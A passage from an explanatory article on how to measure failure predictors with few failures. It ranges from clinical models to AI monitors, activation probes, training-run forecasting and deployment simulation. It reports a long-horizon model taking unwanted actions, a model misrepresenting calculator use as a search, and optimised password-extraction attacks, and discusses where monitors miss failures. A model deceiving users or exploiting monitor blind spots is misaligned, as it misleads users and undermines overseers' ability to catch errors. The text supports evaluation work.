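Other statisticians object to any fixed minimum. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) simulated tests of models with different spreads of predicted risk. In one scenario with a common outcome, the 95% interval for the AUC was 0.14 wide with 100 events and 100 non-events, and 0.09 wide with 200 of each. Whether either interval is narrow enough depends on the decision. Calibration measures, which compare predicted risks with observed ones, often needed more than 200 events.

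Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, call the rules of thumb a starting point but "problematic", and prefer to calculate the required sample size for each model. For a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, an interval no wider than 0.1 for the AUC required 347 patients, 149 of whom would deteriorate. A reasonably precise estimate of the calibration slope, with an interval 0.3 wide, required 949 patients, 408 of whom would deteriorate. Narrowing that interval to 0.2 would have required 2,137 patients, and the researchers doubted that the gain would justify the larger sample.

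Gary Collins, the first author of the 2015 study, also co-wrote both critiques. The two sides agree that a few dozen events are too few for precise estimates. The critics add that even 100 may be too few, and that the number needed depends on what the team wants to measure.

A team whose predictor only flags cases can work out how many failures it needs from the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of failures caught. If the predictor catches 75 of 100 failures, the interval runs from 65% to 83%. If it catches 150 of 200, the interval runs from 68% to 81%. Few AI teams will have 100 independent failures of one kind, so most will have to report a wide interval and limit their claims to match.

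### When the ranking holds but the threshold fails

The AUC measures only how well a predictor ranks cases. If every score rises by the same amount at a new organisation, perhaps because its transcripts are longer, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a fixed threshold flags more cases.

Suppose that at the old organisation ordinary records have scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, failures have an average of 3 with the same spread, and both follow a normal distribution. The team sets the threshold at 2.33, so that 1% of ordinary records exceed it, and then takes the predictor elsewhere:

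| Scores at the new organisation | AUC | Failures caught | Ordinary records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.98 | 75% | 1.0% |
| All higher by 0.5 | 0.98 | 88% | 3.4% |
| All lower by 0.5 | 0.98 | 57% | 0.24% |

In a million ordinary transcripts, the upward shift would increase false alarms from 10,000 to about 34,000. The downward shift is harder to notice, because the operator sees fewer alarms and may take this as good news.

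Calibration can fail in the same way, and checking it takes many events. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Where the model predicted a 90% risk, estimates of the true risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the tests.

A team can reset the threshold at a new organisation without collecting any new failure records, because the false-positive rate depends only on ordinary records. With 3,000 ordinary records, it could set the threshold at the 30th highest score, which would flag 1% of them. The true false-positive rate would probably lie between 0.7% and 1.4%. The team has to measure that rate on different records, since it chose the threshold to fit the first set. It should also read the highest-scoring cases, because any unnoticed failures among them would push the threshold up. Resetting the threshold doesn't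 help if the predictor has become worse at ranking failures above ordinary records.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model for predicting sepsis shows how much performance can drop on independent records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors can treat better if they recognise it early. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, built the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model calculates a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

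*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. The patient developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%). The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. With that many sepsis cases, the 95% interval was narrow (0.62 to 0.64), so chance cannot explain the gap. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations and caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its flags were correct.

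Epic disputed the conclusions in a statement quoted at length in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that they had picked a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to flag more patients. It also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

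The point about the threshold is fair for false alarms, which a higher threshold would have reduced. But the model already missed 67% of cases and would have missed more with a higher threshold, and changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC. Local tuning might have raised the AUC if it included refitting the weights.

Much of the gap probably came from the labels. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition.

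A model trained on such labels can learn to detect that a doctor already suspects sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study that supports this concern. In that study, the model did no better than a coin toss when it used only data from before the patient had received tests or treatment. A predictor of coding failures has the same leak if its input includes the developer's complaint.

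Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found at three sites, so this time performance did not drop sharply. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

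The first version, on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84 depending on the site. A researcher who tested it only at the best of the four sites could have concluded that Epic's original claims were right, because even a very large external test at one site measures performance only at that site.

In the same study, the new version needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, on a scale from 0 to 100, to catch 60% of sepsis cases, even though each site had already fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the false-positive rate ranged from 4% to 17% across the four sites. Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, and leaves hospitals to choose their own after local testing. A threshold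 of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the more careful tests of a probe on separately collected records. The probe is designed to detect conversations in which a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as medical or investment advice, whether or not the model fails.

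The training data were entirely synthetic. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 examples from pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, varying the tone, length, style and language. The researchers used cross-validation on these data to choose layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, and trained probes on its activations. Their preferred design, an attention probe, learns which words in the conversation to weight most heavily.

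They tested the probes on six existing datasets, including medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, and logs of a model using software tools. GPT-4o rated how much was at stake in each record from 1 to 10, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous records and balanced the rest. The probes' average AUC across the six datasets was 0.916. Asking Llama-3.3-70B directly whether each conversation was high-stakes gave 0.929 but took about a million times as much computation, because the probe reuses activations the model has already computed.

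The results were much weaker at a strict false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms affect users directly. They suggest using the probe as a first filter, where a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% might be acceptable, and passing the cases it flags to a check that uses more compute.

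Even the 43% may be optimistic for an operator with a frozen threshold. Researchers normally calculate this detection rate using the threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on the test records themselves, but an operator would have to set the threshold in advance. The probes' calibration varied between datasets, and they mostly rated the stakes lower than GPT-4o did, so a threshold carried over from the synthetic data could miss more high-stakes records. The smallest test set had only 43 low-stakes records, so a 1% false-positive rate allows no false alarms and the detection rate depends on the score of a single low-stakes record, the highest-scoring one.

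The researchers never used two of the six datasets while developing the probes. For the other four, they used a separate subset during development, for example to choose between probe designs and prompts. On one of the two unused datasets, a collection of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the probes beat every alternative except Llama-3.3-70B. On the other, the mental health posts, they did worse than nearly all the alternatives, and the researchers don't know why.

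The labels were less independent than the texts, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data. A probe could score well partly by learning how GPT-4o labels high stakes. To check the labels, the researchers labelled 20 records from each dataset by hand. Their labels matched GPT-4o's in 87% of cases and each other's in 78%, which suggests that GPT-4o's labels are reasonable, though the samples are small. Removing the ambiguous records also made the test easier than real traffic would be.

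For a team with few failures, the most useful result is that a few records from the target setting can improve a probe trained on synthetic data. The researchers continued training such a probe on a few examples from the development subsets, half of them high-stakes. As few as 32 examples improved its performance on the test records, and with more it overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Starting from the synthetic data worked better than using the new examples alone, even with 256 of them. The invented team could do the same with the first failures from a new customer, but it would then have a new predictor and would need further failures from that customer to test it.

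### OpenAI's replay of past incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a test of safeguards on records of real misbehaviour. The company had given some staff access to a model trained to work on its own for very long periods, but paused access after the model took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI then built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it.

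Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying "a small set" of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that it judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It doesn't give the number of replays, the share of misaligned actions caught or the false alarm rate.

The replay was a sensible check, because a safeguard that fails on the incidents that prompted it is not ready. But it cannot show how well the safeguards will handle new incidents. The engineers designed them in response to what had gone wrong, so success on the same cases resembles apparent performance, even if no program was ever trained on those cases.

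OpenAI acknowledges that the model did not necessarily repeat its original actions, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. The replay is therefore slightly more informative than showing the monitor the original transcripts, since some of the actions may have been new. It is also harder to compare with the first run, because the replayed cases may be easier or harder for the monitor. A small sample would be a limitation even if the cases were independent. If the safeguards had caught everything in ten unrelated replays, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

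OpenAI says that, with the safeguards in place, it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. This is a stronger kind of evidence than the replay because it tests the safeguards on a later period, but it counts only what the monitor or the staff noticed. The company's claim in March that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported had the same limitation. OpenAI also kept adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so the version in use was not exactly the one it had tested.

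A company in this position could reserve some incidents before the design work begins, for instance all those after a certain date, and keep the details from the engineers. But when there are only a few incidents, each one reserved might have taught the engineers something they needed. Cross-validation doesn't solve this, because engineers can't forget an incident between folds. The company would lose less by using each new incident as a test when it first appears. It runs a frozen copy of the safeguard on the record, notes whether the safeguard raises an alarm, and only then lets the engineers study what happened.

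## Predicting which models and training runs will fail

The predictors discussed so far mostly score individual prompts or transcripts. A developer may also want to know which models will misbehave once people use them, or which training runs will fail before they finish. When each record is a whole model or run, developers can easily overestimate the sample size, because a single model can produce thousands of transcripts.

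### The sample size is the number of models

Suppose the invented team has 24 fine-tuned models, 12 of which have misbehaved in use. It trains a predictor to identify those 12 from each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts. In a fair test, the predictor classifies 20 of the 24 models correctly, or 83%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 64% to 93%. If the team treated its 24,000 answers as separate records, it would report a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which is far too small because the predictor made only 24 classifications.

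More prompts do help the team measure each model. If it gives P prompts to each of M models to estimate their average misbehaviour rate, the variance of the estimate is

variance = B / M + W / (M × P)

where B is the variance of the true rates between models and W is the variance of single answers within a model. Suppose the true rates average 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between models. With 100 prompts for each of the 24 models, the standard error is about 2.2 points. With 10,000 prompts each, it is still 2.0 points, because extra prompts reduce only the second term.

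Even 24 may be too generous a count. Fine-tuned models often come in families that share a base model or training data, and a predictor that is right about one member will tend to be right about the others. Suppose the 24 models form four families of six, and the correlation between results within a family is 0.6. By the design-effect formula used earlier for sources, the effective sample size is

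24 / (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 24 / 4 = 6

The team's 83% is therefore about as uncertain as five correct answers out of six, for which the interval runs from 44% to 97%. Fine-tuning more models from the same four families would never raise the effective sample size above 6.7 (4 / 0.6). Using one model from each of 24 unrelated families would give an effective sample size of 24.

### Leave-one-family-out

The team can test whether the predictor works on a new family by adapting the leave-one-source-out procedure to hold out one family at a time instead of one source. Two models belong to the same family if one descends from the other, or if they share a base model or a fine-tuning dataset. In each round, the team trains the predictor on 18 models and tests it on the six in the held-out family.

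If each family has three models that misbehave and three that don't, each test compares nine pairs of models. A predictor that guesses at random has a one in 20 chance of ranking all nine pairs correctly, and a one in 160,000 chance of doing so in all four families. Four families can therefore be enough to show that a predictor has learned something that carries over between families.

Four families are not enough to show how well the predictor will do on a fifth. Suppose the four AUCs are 1.00, 0.89, 0.78 and 0.56, which average 0.81. A rough 95% prediction interval for the AUC on another six-member family is 0.13 to above 1, which excludes almost no possible values.

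A predictor's measured skill can depend heavily on which runs are held out. Zhao and colleagues scored forecasts of training curves on a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 means perfect. One predictor trained on past runs scored 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same sweep, a set of runs that differ in a few chosen settings, but only 0.28 when they held out the whole sweep. They also kept runs that resume or branch off from one another together when dividing the data, since these runs share part of their history.

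### Warning signs in a training run

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether monitors could distinguish 100 training runs that later failed from 200 matched healthy runs. With 2% of the training budget left before the failure, the best language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved an AUC of 0.73. With 10% left, the language models' AUCs were between 0.61 and 0.67.

Two monitors built from methods for forecasting training curves scored between 0.43 and 0.48, which is no better than guessing. One of them, LC-PFN, was among the best forecasters of ordinary pretraining curves. A method that extrapolates from the earlier part of a curve can work well on healthy runs and still fail to predict a sudden failure.

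The researchers then simulated monitoring during training, allowing one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The best monitor applied boosted trees, a standard machine-learning method, to statistics of the curve. It caught 41% of the failures, with a confidence interval reaching 51%. A simple binomial interval for 41 out of 100 is 32% to 51%. Language models that also read the run's settings, description and code caught 36%.

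The comparison leaves out a monitor that caught more failures. It raised an alarm when KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, crossed a threshold. But the researchers had used the same criterion to label 38 of the 100 failures. For those runs, the monitor was partly detecting the label, as in the earlier example of a predictor that detects a developer's complaint.

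A false-positive rate of 20% would produce many false alarms in normal use. If 50 of 1,000 runs are going to fail, a monitor that catches 41% of them finds about 20, but it may also flag 190 of the 950 healthy runs. An operator could reasonably use such alarms to decide which runs to inspect, but not to stop runs automatically.

#### Failures that are visible from the start

*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* reports much better results. It covers 23,788 short runs of small image classifiers, in six combinations of network and dataset. After five of 15 epochs (passes through the training data), boosted trees predicted with an AUC of 0.983 to 0.998, depending on the combination, whether a run would finish in the upper half of its group. The researchers tested the trees on a fifth of the configurations, which they had permanently set aside.

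That task concerns relative accuracy, but the study's definition of failure also helps to explain why early prediction is easier there. A run fails if its loss diverges numerically, or if it completes all 15 epochs with an accuracy below a fixed threshold, such as 45% for one network on photographs of common objects. A network that will end with low accuracy is likely to be learning badly from the beginning. The predictor uses training accuracy from the first few epochs, which is an early version of the quantity that decides the label. The failures in Zhao and colleagues' study left much less trace in the log until shortly before they happened.

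The predictor also saw the four settings that varied between runs, such as the learning rate, and the held-out configurations came from the same ranges as the training ones, so the test resembles one with random folds. When the researchers applied predictors to another dataset, the predicted accuracies were much less reliable, mainly because the range of achievable accuracy differed. The ranking of runs remained more reliable. The relevant sample for a claim about new kinds of network or data is the six combinations, not the 23,788 runs. The test was harder than normal use in one respect, because the researchers deliberately chose many configurations near the boundary between success and failure. They recommend using such predictions to inform decisions about computing time, but do not recommend terminating runs automatically.

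#### Stopping coding agents early

A weak predictor can still save money when a failing run is expensive. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to read an agent's three most recent actions and their results, and to stop the agent if it seemed likely to fail its coding task. They used 90 successful runs to set the stopping threshold for GPT-5.6 Luna, aiming to stop at most 5% of successful runs, and then kept the threshold fixed.

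On 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, the monitor stopped only 5% of failing runs and 1% of successful ones. The cost per solved task still fell by 4.5%, after counting the cost of monitoring and the successes lost. On 213 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the monitor cut the cost per solved task by 24%, but it stopped 28% of successful runs, more than five times the intended limit. These tasks come from only three software repositories, so the result may reflect those repositories more than harder tasks in general. Liang and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling whole repositories, and they advise caution because three repositories allow only ten different resamples.

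### How often a training recipe fails

A developer that can't predict which training run will fail may still be able to estimate how often runs fail. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, propose that developers publish this failure rate on a "recipe card". A recipe is everything that determines the result of training except chance: the base model, the data, the procedure, the software and the rules for randomness. Two runs of the same recipe can differ in the order of the training examples or in the starting values of new weights, and sometimes one run works while the other performs no better than chance. The researchers surveyed 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face and found no documentation that stated how often training fails.

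The procedure for writing a recipe card is:

1. Choose a test and a minimum score, called the bar. A run that scores below it counts as a failure.
2. Choose the largest acceptable failure rate, ε, and the largest acceptable chance of wrongly approving a recipe, δ.
3. Fix the number of runs, N, before starting.
4. Run the recipe N times with fresh random seeds and count the failures, k, including runs that the developer would normally discard.
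5. Compute an upper bound U on the failure rate at confidence 1 − δ, using the exact binomial method from the previous section, and approve the recipe only if U is no higher than ε.

With δ = 0.10, five runs without a failure give an upper bound of 37% on the failure rate, and 59 give 3.8%. If ε is also 0.10, a recipe needs at least 22 runs without a failure to be approved. A recipe with three failures in 59 runs, an observed rate of 5%, would narrowly miss approval because its bound is 11.0%. If δ and ε are both 0.01, a recipe needs at least 459 runs without a failure.

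Choi and colleagues compared this rule with more familiar ones. They fine-tuned nine language models to detect hallucinated answers, using four amounts of training data, which gave 36 recipes. They ran each one 59 times and counted a run as failed if its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was below 0.70. The last column shows how often an approved recipe failed in more than 10% of held-out runs, when the rule had seen 29 runs and the test used the other 30:

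| Rule for approving a recipe | Approved after 5 runs | Approved after 59 runs | Approvals that failed too often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score clears the bar | 27 | 27 | 48% |
| Median score clears the bar | 27 | 27 | 48% |
| Bootstrap lower limit for the mean clears the bar | 25 | 27 | 46% |
| Mean minus two standard deviations clears the bar | 16 | 11 | 4% |
| Observed failure rate is at most 10% | 19 | 12 | 9% |
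| Recipe card | 0 | 9 | 0.6% |

The mean doesn't work as a decision rule because it can hide a separate group of collapsed runs. One recipe had a mean of 0.884, well above the bar. Most of its runs scored around 0.97, but 12 of the 59 fell below 0.70, and almost none scored near the mean. A bootstrap interval doesn't help, because it measures only the uncertainty in the mean. Adding runs narrows the interval without changing the share that fail.

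The exact percentages depend on this set of recipes, which all concern one dataset and many of which fail often. With a bar that nearly every run clears, the mean would look much safer. But the reason the mean misleads applies to other recipes too. The recipe card also rejects many acceptable recipes. With 59 runs and both limits at 0.10, it has only about a 40% chance of approving a recipe that fails in 5% of runs.

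The bound applies only to the training recipe that produced the runs, and training on different data counts as a new recipe. One procedure for training BERT-base never failed in 59 runs on question-and-answer data. When the researchers used it on dialogues, 20 of 29 runs fell below the same threshold, as did five of 29 on summaries. These models detect AI failures, so the result also matters for the invented team. If the team retrains its predictor for each new customer, one good result doesn't show how often retraining fails.

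### Forecasting before any failure occurs

A recipe card works with a few dozen runs because the failures it covers happen perhaps once in ten runs. A dangerous response that occurs once in a hundred million prompts would almost certainly not appear in an evaluation of a million prompts, but it would appear about a hundred times in ten billion prompts in deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes estimating such risks by measuring how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure, then extrapolating from the riskiest prompts.

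Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe the steps:

1. Draw M test prompts from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment.
2. For each one, find the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output, and convert it to a risk score, −log(−log p). The score rises with p, and the logarithms are natural.
3. Take the k highest scores, for example the top ten. Estimate the share of prompts that score above the i-th highest as i / (M + 1).
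4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares. If S(τ) is the share of prompts with a score above τ, the line is log S(τ) = aτ + b, where a is negative.
5. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n exceeds, where n is the number of prompts expected in deployment.

Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives the forecast:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Suppose the team tests 999 prompts, and the fitted line has a = −4.507 and b = −15.62. The line then gives these probabilities of an unwanted output:

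| How rare the prompt is | Probability of the unwanted output |
|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.001% |
| One in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One in 10,000 | 1.6% |
| One in 100,000 | 8.3% |
| One in a million | 22% |

The first two rows are within the range of the test, and the others are forecasts. It's possible that none of the 999 prompts produced a failure, yet the riskiest prompt in a million is forecast to cause a failure more than a fifth of the time.

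To check such a forecast, researchers score a much larger set of held-out prompts and compare its highest score with the one the line predicts. In the main example of Jones and colleagues, the held-out set was 100 times the size of the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum ran a similar check on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the unwanted output was a reply that began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and tested it on 2,050, and the highest probability it predicted was about 60 times too low.

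#### When the test lacks a rare kind of prompt

The method assumes that the straight line from the test also holds for the riskiest prompts in deployment. The forecast can be too high or too low if the line is actually a curve, as it is when scores follow a normal distribution. It will be too low, sometimes by a large amount, if deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks.

Schwarzer and Niekum built the second problem into an experiment in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a program had optimised against the model, and the rest were ordinary attempts to extract the password. If the prompts are independent draws, a test set of 44 has an 87% chance of containing no optimised attack, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test set contains none, the line describes only the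 ordinary attempts. They point out that if scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that sees only common prompts can predict the rare scores.

They therefore trained the model to reduce the forecast error, repeatedly dividing a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set and measuring the error each time. On new passwords, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 when they trained the model only to leak less. In a simulated grid world with rare traps, it fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training to improve the agent's performance. A version of the method that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

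Training a model this way can also make it more dangerous, because a forecast becomes accurate if the model's risk rises to match it. In a version without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main safeguard blocks adjustments that would raise a prompt's risk score.

The method does not solve the problem of unknown kinds of prompt, because developers cannot train a model on attacks they have not thought of. The training prompts in these experiments included the optimised attacks, so the model learned to handle the same rare kind of prompt that appeared in the final test. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so it is also unclear how well the method works for much larger ones.

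### Replaying conversations with a new model

For failures that are common enough to count, a developer can estimate a new model's failure rates more directly. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes real conversations with an older model, removes the older model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. A language model then labels each new reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast rate of that misbehaviour after release. Unlike the replay of past incidents in the previous section, this method uses ordinary conversations, most of which contain no failure.

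*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind the announcement, compares the forecasts with later use. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, including disallowed sexual content and lying to users about tools. They then applied the same labelling procedure to about 700,000 samples of real traffic from the second and third weeks after release. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models.

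According to OpenAI, the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts usually got the direction right. On the 13 such changes where a comparison was possible, they were right 12 times, while OpenAI's older method, which tests each model on prompts that had caused trouble before, was right seven times.

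The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They separated this cause from changes in what users ask by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which kept the requests the same. They estimate that without the simulation differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

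#### Whether the forecasts came first

OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning the researchers recorded them before seeing the results. According to the paper's appendix, they registered the first set on March 6, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered revised forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison, both of which had favoured their method.

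The appendix reports tests against two rivals at each stage. One rival simply assumes that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model, and the other is based on the prompts that had caused trouble before. A small p-value would favour the replay method:

| Forecasts | Against previous rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Revised, outcomes still unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
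| After corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

At every stage, the replay method failed to clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. That assumption was hard to beat because many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to its predecessor's. The replay was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine whose rates changed less, but a developer does not know in advance which rates will change. The evidence against the older method is stronger, although Williams and colleagues say that the final p-value should not count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

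The study uses about 1.3 million conversations, but its conclusion is also limited because it tests forecasts for only a few closely related models, and only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes. The forecasts for the 20 kinds of misbehaviour are not independent tests, because one flaw in the simulation can distort many of them at once. The result is good evidence of how the method performed for GPT-5.4, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform for a model with new tools or a different group of users.

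The same language model labelled the replies before and after release, so any kind of deception it consistently misses will be absent from both figures.

OpenAI says its replays cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, a developer has to search for dangerous prompts or, as Jones and colleagues do, extrapolate from near misses.

Outside researchers can try a weaker version of the method with public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection gathered in 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Predictions from the public conversations correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.
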